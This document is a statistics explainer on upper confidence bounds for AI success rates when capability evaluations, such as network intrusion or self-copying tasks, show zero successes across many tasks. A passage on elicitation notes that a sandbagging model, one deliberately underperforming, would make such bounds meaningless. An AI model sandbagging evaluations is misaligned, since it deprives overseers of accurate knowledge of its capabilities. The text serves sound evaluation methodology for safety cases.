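# Upper bounds on AI success rates when many capability tasks show zero successes

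## What zero successes show about one task

AI developers, and the outside groups that test models for them, look for dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks that require one, such as breaking into a practice network or copying its own files to an outside server. An *attempt* is one complete try by the model at one task, which the evaluator scores as a success or a failure. Sometimes a model fails every attempt at every task, which produces an *all-zero record*. The developer would like to conclude from this record that the model cannot do these things. How far the record supports that conclusion depends on the number of attempts, the number of tasks and the exact wording of the claim. A single task is the simplest case, and the methods for many tasks all start from it.

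### Inability arguments

A *safety case* is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. An *inability argument* is a safety case, or part of one, that rests on the system being too weak to cause the harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the usual steps. A red team (people who act as attackers) works out how the system or its users might bring about an unacceptable outcome. The team then designs proxy tasks such that a system unable to do them could not carry out those strategies either. Finally, the developer shows that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning (extra training on those tasks).

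*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments and that later ones mostly would not, because systems would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Inability arguments are still in use. Google DeepMind made one about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a developer did not intend, and outside reviewers examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

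*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) breaks a capability evaluation into four steps: map the relevant capabilities, choose tasks that measure them, run each task and turn the result into a probability that the model can solve it, and combine those probabilities. Balesni and colleagues add that evaluators usually leave the probabilities unstated. An upper bound belongs in the third step. Estimating a success rate of zero from an all-zero record is too strong, since a model with a 1% success rate will fail ten attempts in a row about 90% of the time. For tasks that are too hard for current models, Balesni and colleagues mention breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating from those. The alternative is to keep the task whole and ask which success rates the failures rule out.

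### The exact bound and the rule of three

Let p be the *success rate*, the probability that one attempt at the task succeeds under the tested set-up. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. At some value of p it drops to α, the error allowance, which by convention is usually 5%. To find that value, set the two equal and solve:

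(1 − p)^n = α

1 − p = α^(1/n)

p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any success rate above this value would have produced the all-zero record with probability less than α. The value is therefore an *upper confidence bound*, a limit calculated from the data by a method whose results fall below the true success rate in at most a fraction α of repetitions. With ten attempts and α = 0.05, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 25.9%. This result is weak because it does not rule out a model that succeeds one time in four, which would fail all ten attempts with probability 5.6%.

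The bound 1 − α^(1/n) can be simplified by writing α^(1/n) as e^(−ln(1/α)/n). For small x, 1 − e^(−x) is close to x, so the bound is close to ln(1/α)/n. At α = 0.05, the numerator is 2.996, or about 3. This gives the *rule of three*, which puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/n after n failures and no successes. Because 1 − e^(−x) is less than x for all positive x, the approximation always overestimates the bound, by a lot when n is small and very little when n is large.

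| Attempts, all failed | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

The rule comes from medicine, where the zero is good news about a treatment. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, trace it to a 1981 note by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In that article's main example, which they retell, radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The clean record is so uninformative because, if the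 new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the same reminder to surgeons who were reporting no disasters in their keyhole operations. Applied to the published series, the rule gave upper bounds on the rate of catastrophic vascular injury ranging from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Reports of zero often omitted any such bound. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the common approximate methods fail when no events have been observed. The textbook interval's width depends on the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were known to be exactly zero.

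The exact formula is a special case of the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which covers any number of successes. For k successes in n attempts, the bound is the largest p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer successes is at least α. With k = 0 that chance is (1 − p)^n, which gives the formula above. With one success in ten attempts the bound is 39.4%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a paper on language models that grade answers, includes a short proof that the true rate exceeds the bound in at most a fraction α of repetitions. The true rate exceeds the bound only when the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of seeing that count or a lower one is below α. Counts that low occur in at most a fraction α of repetitions.

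Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. With zero successes, the true rate cannot lie below the lower limit, so only the upper 2.5% applies. GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains that the "95%" interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence. For ten failures in ten attempts, the upper limit of that interval is 30.8%, compared with 25.9% for the one-sided bound. Either number is fine as long as the report states which one it is.

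An evaluator who plans ahead will want the formula the other way round. Let δ be the *tolerance*, the success rate that the evaluator wants to rule out. The number of attempts needed, all of them failures, is

n = ln(1/α) / (−ln(1 − δ)),

rounded up. At 95% confidence a tolerance of 10% takes 29 attempts, 5% takes 59, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. The cost grows roughly as 1/δ, so a tolerance ten times stricter means about ten times as many attempts. Raising the confidence is much cheaper: at a tolerance of 5%, going from 95% to 99% raises the number from 59 to 90.

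### What 95% confidence promises

Suppose an evaluator runs 59 attempts at a task and, if all fail, *clears* the task, meaning claims that the model's success rate on it is below 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, all 59 attempts fail with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%. If the true rate is 10%, the probability is 0.2%. So whatever the true rate, this rule produces a *false clearance* (clearing a task whose success rate is at or above the 5% tolerance) in fewer than one in twenty repetitions, which is what the 95% confidence level describes.

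The 95% describes how often the rule avoids a false claim over many evaluations, not the probability that this particular model's success rate is below 5%. Suppose a thousand models each have a success rate of exactly 5%. About 48 of them will fail all 59 attempts, and the evaluator will wrongly clear them. The rule is then wrong in fewer than 5% of the thousand cases, as intended, but wrong about every model it cleared. To say how probable it is that a cleared model is below the tolerance, one needs to know or assume how common capable models were to begin with (the prior probability). Jovanovic and Levy (1997) showed that a person who starts out treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then sees n failures and no successes, ends up with a 95% probability that the rate is below roughly 3/(n + 1). In the contrast-agent example this is 1.786%, compared with 1.796% from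 the rule of three. This near agreement probably explains why so many people read a confidence bound as a probability without being far off, but it depends on that starting assumption.

The bound is also not an estimate of the success rate. Winkler and colleagues show how using it as one can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby has the disorder, while using the observed rate of zero gives certainty. The higher false-positive rate, meant to be cautious, makes a true illness look unlikely. Evaluators who use per-task bounds in a larger risk calculation should expect similarly misleading results.

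The bound is also per attempt, and a model in use may make a great many attempts. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain the rule of three as meaning that when none of n patients has shown an event, it is still quite possible that three of the next n will. A model that has failed all 299 attempts could still have a success rate just under 1%. At a rate of 1%, the probability of at least one success in a hundred further attempts is 63%.

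### What the calculation assumes

The step from 1 − p to (1 − p)^n assumes that attempts are *independent*. If a model is set to always give the same output for the same input, ten runs on one unchanging task count as one attempt, and the bound after one failed attempt is 95%. Faults shared between attempts can also invalidate the bound. If a broken tool server makes success impossible throughout one evaluation in ten, then at least one evaluation in ten will record zero successes however capable the model is, which exceeds the 5% error allowance.

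Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial, and that a second requires starting again with no shared state. Kaur considers counting each probe as a separate trial the most likely way to misuse the arithmetic in the evaluator's favour.

The formula also treats p as the same in every attempt. If p varies but the attempts are independent, n failures are never more likely than they would be at the average rate. The bound therefore still holds for the average rate over the attempts made, but not necessarily for the highest rate among them.

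Everything so far concerns p under the tested *set-up*, meaning this version of the model with these prompts and tools and this much time. A better prompt or a new tool may give a different p, which the old results do not measure. Balesni and colleagues therefore list sufficient elicitation among the assumptions of any inability argument, meaning that the evaluators have brought out close to the model's best performance. This includes the assumption that the model is not *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case objected that the company had not shown the absence of sandbagging, and that tests of behaviour on specific tasks cannot by themselves establish that a capability is absent. More attempts do not answer that objection, because if a model is holding back, 10,000 failures put a tight bound on how often it succeeds while doing so, but not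 on how often it could succeed.

Finally, the evaluator should fix the number of attempts in advance and count all of them. Stopping at the first success does no harm, because it leaves no all-zero record to report. Stopping early while every attempt has failed gives a smaller n and a looser bound, and it can miss rare successes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends evaluations early to save money but, to avoid missing rare successes, is much slower to stop when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The danger is restarting the count after a success. An evaluator who keeps going until 59 failures come in a row will eventually get them from any model that sometimes fails. With a true success rate of 5%, this takes about 390 attempts on average. A team can innocently do something close to this if it finds a reason to discard a successful run and begins again.

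### One named task, a list of tasks, a whole suite

Now take a suite of m tasks with success rates p_1, p_2, …, p_m, and suppose the model has failed every attempt at every task. The evaluator could use this record to support quite different claims.

One kind of claim is about a single named task, for instance that the success rate on stealing a password is below 5%. The evaluator chose the task before seeing any results, and the claim does not involve the other m − 1 tasks.

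Another kind of claim is about each task in a list: p_1 is below δ, p_2 is below δ, and so on to p_m. Readers may use these m statements separately. For example, one team might rely on the result for password theft and another on the result for self-copying. Each statement can be false on its own, and the chance that at least one is false is called the family-wise error rate.

A claim about the whole suite is a single statement that all m success rates lie below δ. The developer makes it if all the tasks pass and otherwise claims nothing. Many inability arguments seem to have this form, because one dangerous task that the model can do would refute them.

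All three differ from a claim about the average. Ten tasks with 30 failed attempts each make 300 failures, and pooling them bounds the average success rate at 1.0%. One of the ten could still have a rate of 9%, with the other nine at zero. In Kaur's worked example, 520 different prompts produce no harmful output, which gives a pooled bound of 0.57%. This limits the average over the prompts, but the model could still often give a harmful answer to one of them.

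The list and the suite claim both amount to p_i < δ for every i. If a task fails its test, a developer who made a list can remove that task and keep the rest, but a developer who made a claim about the suite has to withdraw the whole claim. Much of the disagreement over whether to correct for the number of tasks is about which of the two an evaluator is making.

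## First view: correct every bound so that all hold at once

Suppose an evaluator wants to clear each of 100 tasks at a tolerance of 5%. The single-task rule, which has 95% confidence, clears a task if 59 attempts all fail, and the evaluator applies it to every task. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is exactly 5% on all 100 tasks, so that any clearance is false. All 59 attempts at a given task fail with probability 0.95^59, or 4.85%, so the evaluator falsely clears about five tasks on average. If results on different tasks are independent, the probability of no false clearances is (1 − 0.0485)^100, or 0.7%. The evaluator therefore has a 99.3% chance of making at least one false claim, even though the rule has 95% confidence for each task.

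Milder cases can also produce a false clearance. If the model has a success rate of 5% on ten of the tasks and zero on the other ninety, the chance of a false clearance is 39%. If its rate is 10%, twice the tolerance, on all 100 tasks, the chance is 18%. At 20% on all 100, the chance is only about 0.02%, so false clearances mostly involve tasks on which the true rate is at the tolerance or a little above it.

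Statisticians call a set of claims whose errors they count together a *family*, hence the term "family-wise error rate". John Tukey developed the idea in 1953. On this view, the evaluator should keep the family-wise error rate at or below α whatever the true success rates are. That requires *simultaneous bounds*, one for each task, that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α.

### Dividing up the error allowance

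The usual method relies on the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The sum can be too high because it counts a repetition with two false clearances twice. The *Bonferroni correction* applies this rule by giving each of m tasks an error allowance of α/m, so the probability of any false clearance is at most m × α/m, which is α. With 100 tasks and α at 5%, each task gets an allowance of 0.05%, so the evaluator needs 99.95% confidence in each bound to have 95% confidence in all of them. The correction also reduces the average number of false clearances, which equals the sum of the probabilities, from 4.85 in the example to less than 0.05.

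This argument holds regardless of how the results on different tasks are related. That attracted Dunn (1961), who applied the inequality to confidence intervals in *Multiple Comparisons Among Means*. She wanted intervals for several averages, or for differences between them, that would all be correct together with a chosen probability, and the inequality let her construct them without knowing how the estimates were correlated. She thought the method "so simple and so general" that somebody must have used it before, but she could not find it in print.

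Dunn compared her intervals with Henry Scheffé's, which cover every possible comparison between the averages, including any that a researcher thinks of after looking at the data. Dunn's intervals cover only the comparisons that the researcher listed beforehand, but are often shorter. For 50 comparisons among ten averages in large samples, they are 0.8 times as long as Scheffé's and need about 64% as many observations for the same precision.

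An evaluator must also fix the list of tasks before seeing any results, but afterwards anyone may use whichever bounds they need. Dunn noted that a researcher can list a very large set of comparisons in advance and then calculate intervals for only some of them. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) applies this to auditing differential privacy, a standard that limits how much a system's output reveals about any one person in its data. The auditor fixes m candidate thresholds, calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound for each with the error allowance divided among them, and reports the threshold with the best result. This needs no further correction, because a guarantee that covers all m bounds covers the one the auditor picks. Similarly, a security team could look through 100 corrected capability bounds, take only the one for password theft, and still rely on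 the 95% guarantee.

If results on different tasks are independent, the union bound is slightly wasteful, because the evaluator can multiply probabilities instead of adding them. With an allowance of a for each task, the probability of no false clearance is at least (1 − a)^m. Setting this equal to 1 − α and solving gives

a = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m).

This is the *Šidák correction*. For 100 tasks it allows 0.0513% per task, compared with Bonferroni's 0.05%.

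The correction is named after Šidák, whose 1967 paper *Rectangular Confidence Regions for the Means of Multivariate Normal Distributions* proved a conjecture of Dunn's. Dunn had conjectured, and proved in special cases, that intervals built as though the estimates were independent will all hold at once at least as often when the estimates are in fact correlated. Šidák proved this for every pattern of correlation, but only for two-sided intervals around the means of normally distributed measurements. The multiplication above is enough for independent tasks, but because counts of successes are not normally distributed, the theorem does not by itself justify using the correction when results on different tasks depend on one another.

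The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections give almost the same answer. *Measured or Real?* (2026) calculates both for 210 simultaneous intervals in a comparison of language models on the ARC benchmark. Each interval extends 3.675 standard errors on either side of the estimate under Bonferroni and 3.668 under Šidák, a difference of 0.2%.

### How many attempts each task needs

To apply the Bonferroni correction to an all-zero record, replace α by α/m in the one-task formulas. After n failures and no successes on each task, the upper bound for every task is

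1 − (α/m)^(1/n),

and to clear every task at tolerance δ the evaluator needs

n = ln(m/α) / (−ln(1 − δ))

attempts per task, rounded up. The rule of three changes in the same way. Its numerator was ln(1/α), about 3 at 95% confidence. It is now ln(m/α), which equals ln(1/α) + ln m, so the bound is roughly (3 + ln m)/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls ln(m/α)/n the multiplicity-corrected rule of three.

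The following table gives the attempts needed when the tolerance and the family-wise error rate are both 5%. The last column shows the corrected bound for an evaluator who makes only 59 attempts per task.

| Tasks | Bonferroni allowance per task | Attempts per task, Bonferroni | Attempts per task, Šidák | Total attempts, Bonferroni | Bonferroni bound after 59 failures per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
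| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 | 59 | 4.95% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 104 | 103 | 1,040 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 149 | 148 | 14,900 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 194 | 193 | 194,000 | 15.5% |

Going from one task to a thousand raises the attempts needed per task from 59 to 194, a little more than threefold. Each tenfold increase in the number of tasks adds about 45 attempts per task, and each doubling adds about 13.5.

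The growth is this slow because each further attempt multiplies the chance of an unbroken run of failures by a constant factor. For a task with a true success rate of 5%, that factor is 0.95, so about 13.5 further attempts halve the chance. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the average number of false clearances, and about 13.5 more attempts at each task bring it back to where it was. Raising the confidence level for a single task to 99% took few extra attempts for the same reason. The 90 attempts required for 99% confidence are also what each task needs when the Bonferroni correction is applied to five tasks, since 5% divided by five is 1%.

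The proportional increase hardly depends on the tolerance. A stricter tolerance raises both the number of attempts per task that each doubling of the tasks adds (about 69 at a tolerance of 1%) and the number needed for a single task. In either case, each doubling adds about 23% of the single-task number. With 100 tasks, each task needs about 2.5 times as many attempts as a single task would alone, and with a million tasks, only about 5.6 times as many.

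Dunn's tables show similarly slow growth for normal means. In large samples, going from 10 to 100 comparisons widens each interval from 2.81 to 3.48 standard errors on either side. Keeping the original width would take about 53% more observations. In the table above, the same step raises the number of attempts from 104 to 149, an increase of 43%.

A reader can check a published record in the same way without recalculating any bounds. The check multiplies the number of tasks by (1 − δ)^n, the probability that all n attempts fail on a task whose success rate equals the tolerance δ. If the product is at most 5%, the record supports the claim that every task's success rate is below the tolerance. For 100 tasks with 149 attempts each, the product is 4.8%. With 59 attempts each, it is 485%, so the record supports only the weaker claim that every success rate is below 12.1%.

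### Why a cleverer correction cannot avoid the growth

The union bound gives only an upper limit on the family-wise error rate, so one might suspect that the logarithm comes from slack in the inequality. An exact calculation rules this out. Take m independent tasks, each with a true success rate of exactly δ, and an evaluator who clears every task that shows no success in n attempts. The probability of at least one false clearance is exactly

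1 − (1 − (1 − δ)^n)^m.

To keep this at or below α, the evaluator needs (1 − δ)^n to be at most 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m), which is the Šidák allowance. That allowance is always smaller than −ln(1 − α)/m, or about 0.0513/m when α is 5%. Taking logarithms shows that n has to exceed

(ln m + 2.970) / (−ln(1 − δ)).

The Bonferroni correction uses the same expression with 2.996 in place of 2.970. At a tolerance of 5%, this adds half an attempt, however long the list is. The Šidák column in the table is a whole attempt lower only because of rounding. So for this clearing rule, no sharper inequality could reduce the requirement by more than half an attempt before rounding.

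Any fixed number of attempts per task becomes too few as the list of tasks grows. For 10 tasks, 104 attempts each are enough. For 1,000 tasks, each with a true success rate of 5%, 104 attempts each would produce about five false clearances on average, and at least one with probability 99.2%. This is almost exactly the failure in the opening example.

Šidák gave a matching argument for normal means. If a researcher knows nothing about the correlations, the intervals must be valid even when the estimates are independent, so they cannot be shorter than independence requires. An evaluator could do better only by knowing something about how the tasks are related. For example, if success on one task always came with success on all the others, 59 attempts would be enough for any number of tasks.

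The proof also depends on the evaluator's rule. In the opening example, about 95 of the 100 tasks show at least one success, and the evaluator falsely clears the five or so that remain. A developer who would drop the entire claim after a single success would clear nothing there, which is why claims about a whole suite need different treatment. Someone who plans to clear whichever tasks show no successes lacks that protection, even if every task happens to show none, because the family-wise error rate depends on the rule, and this rule would also have made claims from mixed results.

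*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* makes a related criticism. The paper examines how common the most common category missing from a sample could be. It describes the corrected rule of three as simple and robust but conservative, because the formula allows for every category being unseen when usually only some are. This criticism is weaker when no task has shown a success.

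### Total attempts and fixed budgets

Attempts per task grow in proportion to ln(m/α), but every task needs its own attempts, so the total grows in proportion to m ln(m/α), which is faster than the number of tasks. Clearing 100 tasks takes 14,900 attempts, compared with 5,900 if the evaluator applied the uncorrected rule to each. Running 100 tasks instead of one multiplies the total by 100, and the correction multiplies it by about another 2.5.

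*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) uses the same expression, −ln(α/k)/n, to bound the probability of a symbol that never appears in n draws from an alphabet of k symbols. Each draw is evidence about all k symbols, because seeing one symbol means not seeing the others. The total number of draws needed for a given bound therefore grows only logarithmically with k. In an AI evaluation, an attempt at breaking into a network does not directly count as an attempt at copying files, so the evaluator has to run separate attempts at each task.

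Often the budget comes first. Suppose an evaluator can afford 1,000 attempts in all, divides them equally, and sees no successes.

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Uncorrected 95% bound per task | Bonferroni bound per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 100 | 2.95% | 5.2% |
| 20 | 50 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 10 | 25.9% | 53.2% |

With 100 tasks, the evaluator cannot rule out that the model succeeds half the time on one of them. At a success rate of 50%, ten failures in a row on a single task have a probability of only about one in a thousand, but this could happen on any of the 100 tasks. If the true rate were 50% on all of them, at least one would show ten straight failures with probability 9.3%, which is more than the 5% the evaluator has allowed.

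In the table, moving from 10 tasks to 100 raises the uncorrected bound from 2.95% to 25.9%, because each task gets a tenth of the attempts. The correction then roughly doubles the bound, to 53%. An evaluator who dropped the correction would still have a weak bound of 26%.

With 1,000 attempts and a tolerance of 5%, an evaluator can clear at most nine tasks with the correction and 16 without it. Cutting the list to nine makes each bound strong enough, but the evaluator then learns nothing directly about the tasks left out. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the nine represent the dangerous capabilities, which can't be determined from the formula.

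### Unequal allowances

The allowances can differ between tasks, because the union bound only requires that they add up to α or less. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* states the bound in this general form. Unequal allowances can reduce the number of attempts needed when the evaluator sets a stricter tolerance for some tasks than for others.

Task i, with allowance α_i and tolerance δ_i, needs about ln(1/α_i)/δ_i attempts. Halving its allowance therefore adds about 0.69/δ_i attempts, which is 69 for a tolerance of 1% but only about 7 for a tolerance of 10%, so it makes sense to give more of the allowance to the stricter task. The total number of attempts is smallest when moving a little allowance from one task to another no longer changes it. The derivative of ln(1/α_i)/δ_i with respect to α_i is −1/(α_i δ_i), so this happens when α_i δ_i is the same for every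 task. The best allowances are therefore proportional to 1/δ_i.

Take two tasks with tolerances of 1% and 10% and a total allowance of 5%. An equal split gives each 2.5%, and the exact formula then asks for 368 and 36 attempts, or 404 in all. Under the best split, the strict task gets ten times the allowance of the other, 4.55% against 0.45%. The numbers become 308 and 52, or 360 in all, a saving of 11%. (The approximation ln(1/α_i)/δ_i gives slightly higher totals, about 406 and 363.)

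The saving shrinks on longer lists. With 50 tasks at each of the two tolerances, equal allowances take 41,500 attempts and the best allocation takes 39,300, about 5% fewer. Each allowance is so small that shifting some of it between tasks makes little difference to its logarithm.

The allowances can also account for differences in cost. If one attempt at task i costs c_i, the total cost is lowest when the allowances are proportional to c_i/δ_i. Suppose two tasks both have a tolerance of 5%, but an attempt at one costs 20 times as much as an attempt at the other, perhaps because it takes a full day of computing. With equal allowances, the evaluator makes 72 attempts at each task, which costs as much as 1,512 cheap attempts. If the expensive task gets 20 times the allowance of the other, the evaluator makes 60 expensive attempts and 118 cheap ones, which costs as much as 1,318 cheap attempts.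 The expensive task then needs only one more attempt than it would if it were the only task.

The evaluator has to choose the allowances before seeing any results. Someone who gave the entire 5% to a task after seeing that it had no successes would be using the uncorrected rule.

### Evidence from simulations, and what to count

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Šidák correction for simultaneous intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. Arawjo based the recommendation on simulated results for 3 to 20 systems answering the same items, putting an interval around the difference between every pair of systems and counting how often all the intervals contained the true differences at once. The simulations compared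 Bonferroni and Šidák with two methods that resample the data to account for correlations.

Šidák's average coverage never fell below the intended 95% for any type of data or sample size, but in the worst combination of conditions, all the intervals contained their true values at once only 89.7% of the time. With 300 simulated repetitions per combination, chance probably explains only part of that shortfall. One of the resampling methods had coverage as low as 3.3% on pass-or-fail data.

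These results are weaker evidence for Šidák over Bonferroni than they seem. In the simulations, Šidák's intervals were about 5% narrower on pass-or-fail data and 9% narrower on ratings from 1 to 5. The choice of correction cannot produce gaps that large. It changed the width by 0.2% in *Measured or Real?*, and the difference would stay well under 1% for ordinary intervals with any number of comparisons. The gaps probably come from some other difference in how the software built the two sets of intervals.

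The simulations also addressed a different problem, because they tested differences between systems rather than upper bounds on one model's success rate for each of many tasks. For an all-zero record with independent attempts, the chance of error can be calculated directly from the exact formula, so there is no need to estimate it by simulation.

Arawjo also tested intervals for a single success rate, which is closer to the problem here. Across true rates from 2% to 98%, the Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never fell below the intended 95%. Coverage fell as low as 90.8% for the Wilson interval, a popular approximation and the package's default, and 16.6% for the textbook interval.

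Approximations need particular care once the evaluator has divided the error allowance among tasks. After 59 failures and no successes, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 4.4%, which is lower than the exact bound of 4.95%. After 149 failures and no successes, with the 5% allowance divided among 100 tasks, the Wilson bound is 6.8%, which is higher than the exact bound of 4.97%. The exact formula avoids both errors and is no harder to calculate.

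The evaluator also has to decide how many ways to divide the error allowance. Ivry (2026), in *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models*, tests whether compressing sound recordings makes a model answer questions about them less accurately. Ivry makes three claims: that one compression setting keeps the overall increase in errors within a tolerance, that the same setting does too much damage on one type of question, chosen in advance using separate data, and that an alternative setting stays within the tolerance on every type of question. Each claim gets a third of the 5% allowance. Each also depends on two counts, the answers that compression made wrong and those it corrected, so Ivry halves each share and calculates exact binomial bounds at 0.83% each.

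The claim about every type of question involves many more bounds than the other two claims. Ivry does not divide its allowance by the number of types, because the audit approves the alternative setting only if every type passes, which makes the approval a single claim.

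## Second view: a claim about the whole suite needs no correction

Ivry's audit approves a compression setting only if every type of question passes. An evaluator who works this way can test each item at the full 5% error allowance, however many items there are. The argument comes from quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considered a buyer who judges from samples whether a product meets several standards at once. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet all nine standards set by the American Society for Testing and Materials to be acceptable. These included withstanding a pull of 50 pounds and 15,000 cycles of abrasion, keeping its colour in water, and passing a flammability test.

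Berger's rule tests each standard separately at level α, so fabric that does not meet a standard has a probability of at most α of passing its test. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Berger suspected that the rule was too simple to be new, but he could not find it in the literature. Statisticians now call it an intersection-union test. Saikali and Berger (1998), in *More Powerful Tests for the Sign Testing Problem*, credit the first descriptions to Gleser in 1973 and to the version of Berger's report that a journal published in 1982. A plainer name is the *all-or-nothing rule*, because it clears every task if each passes its own uncorrected test and otherwise clears none.

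### Why the error does not grow with the list

Suppose the fabric falls short of at least one standard, say the one for tear strength. The buyer accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests, including the one for tear strength. The probability that it wrongly passes that test is at most α, so the probability that the buyer accepts it is also at most α. The same reasoning applies whichever standard the fabric falls short of.

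The proof assumes nothing about how the nine results are related, which was much of its appeal. Some of the fabric measurements are continuous and others are counts, and some are probably correlated. Berger thought it would be very difficult to write a realistic joint model of all nine, while a test for each was easy to find.

For an AI evaluation, each standard is that the success rate on a task is below the tolerance. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* retell the fabric example with two standards, one of which has nearly this form. It requires the probability of passing a flammability test to exceed 0.95, which is a tolerance of 5% for failures. If 59 samples are tested and all pass, the fabric meets this standard with 95% confidence. Likewise, if a model fails all 59 attempts at every task in a suite, the evaluator may claim with 95% confidence that every success rate is below 5%,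 however many tasks the suite has. A hundred tasks take 5,900 attempts in total, compared with 14,900 under the Bonferroni correction.

After an all-zero record, the evaluator can also quote the result for any single task. If the statement about password theft is false, so is the statement about the whole suite, so the same 5% chance of error covers all the individual statements together. The all-or-nothing rule therefore keeps the family-wise error rate within 5%, as the Bonferroni correction does. The two methods differ in what the evaluator may say after a success.

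### The worst case

The rule is most likely to err when the model's success rate is exactly at the tolerance on one task and zero on all the others. Only that task can then show a success, so the evaluator wrongly clears the suite with probability 0.95^59, or 4.85%. Berger proved that the worst case generally has this form, with one standard just missed and all the others met by a wide margin. The evaluator needs all 59 attempts per task, because with 58 the error in this case would be 5.1%.

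The logarithm in the Bonferroni correction comes from the opposite case, where every task has a true success rate equal to the tolerance. The table compares the two rules on 100 independent tasks with 59 attempts each. Some tasks have a true success rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of zero.

| Tasks with a true rate of 5% | Chance of a false clearance if the evaluator clears each task that shows no success | Chance of a false clearance under the all-or-nothing rule |
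|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85% | 4.85% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.24% |
| 5 | 22% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 10 | 39% | 1 in 14 trillion |
| 100 | 99.3% | less than 1 in 10^131 |

An evaluator who clears tasks one by one risks another false claim with each further task at 5%. Under the all-or-nothing rule, each further task instead gives the model another chance to succeed, and a single success stops the evaluator from claiming anything.

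A developer loses this protection if it plans to respond to a success by limiting its claim to the tasks that had none. The rule may be hard to follow, because a developer that sees a success on one task and none on the other 99 has an obvious reason to report only the 99.

### A bound on the largest success rate

An evaluator with no tolerance in mind may simply want a number to report. One option is to calculate the ordinary 95% bound for every task, without correction, and report the largest. This is a valid 95% upper bound on the highest true success rate in the suite. We don't know which task has that rate, but it is the same task in every repetition of the evaluation, so its own bound falls below its true rate in at most 5% of repetitions. The largest bound is at least as high as that task's bound, so it falls below the highest true rate no more often.

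After 59 failures on every task, each task's bound is 4.95%, so the largest bound is also 4.95%. The Bonferroni correction gives a much higher bound of 12.1% for 100 tasks, although both methods claim to bound every rate at once. They differ in what an evaluator can safely report when some tasks show successes. Suppose the true rate is 5% on all 100 tasks. There is then a 94% chance that at least one task will show seven or more successes in 59 attempts, which gives a bound of 21% or higher. An evaluator who reports only the largest bound would then be correct that every rate is below it. Reporting each task's own bound would lead to false claims, because about five tasks would be reported as having rates below 4.95%. The extra attempts under the Bonferroni correction let the evaluator report low bounds for some tasks even when others show many successes.

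If the numbers of attempts differ, the task with the fewest attempts determines the largest bound. With 100 failures on each of nine tasks and 10 failures on a tenth, that bound is 25.9%. The all-or-nothing rule can be more precise, because each task can have its own tolerance, as each of the fabric's standards did. The evaluator decides beforehand to claim, if there are no successes, that the first nine rates are each below 2.95% and the tenth is below 25.9%. If any of these ten statements is false, the probability of seeing no successes was at most 5%.

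### A bound on the sum of the success rates

Berger's proof uses the failures on only one task. If results on different tasks are independent, this ignores most of the evidence, and the full record must rule out much more than rates of 5% or above. For example, if the true rate were 4% on each of 100 tasks, the claim that every rate is below 5% would be correct, but the chance of the model failing all 5,900 attempts would be less than 1 in 10^104.

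With n attempts at each of m independent tasks, the probability of an all-zero record is

(1 − p_1)^n × (1 − p_2)^n × … × (1 − p_m)^n.

Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), this is at most

exp(−n(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m)).

If the success rates added up to ln(1/α)/n or more, the probability of seeing no successes on any task would be at most α. With α = 0.05, the evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the sum of the rates is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three applied to the sum of m rates instead of a single rate.

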